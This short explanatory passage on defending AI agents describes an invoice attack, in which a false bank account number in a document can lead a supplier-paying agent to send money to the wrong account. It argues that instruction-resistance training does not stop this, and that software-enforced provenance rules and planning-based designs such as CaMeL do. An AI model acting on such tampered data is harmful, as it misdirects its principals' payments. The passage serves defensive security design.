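Some attacks, such as a false bank account number in an invoice, contain no instructions, so training a model to resist malicious instructions doesn't stop them. To prevent the invoice attack, software must enforce a rule about where account numbers may come from.

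A strong model is still useful because it can catch a misleading answer or a suspicious value that a policy allows. It may be enough protection for an agent that only drafts text for a person to read. Better models also strengthen the case for using designs like CaMeL in an agent that can pay suppliers, because having to plan in advance reduced task success least for the strongest models.
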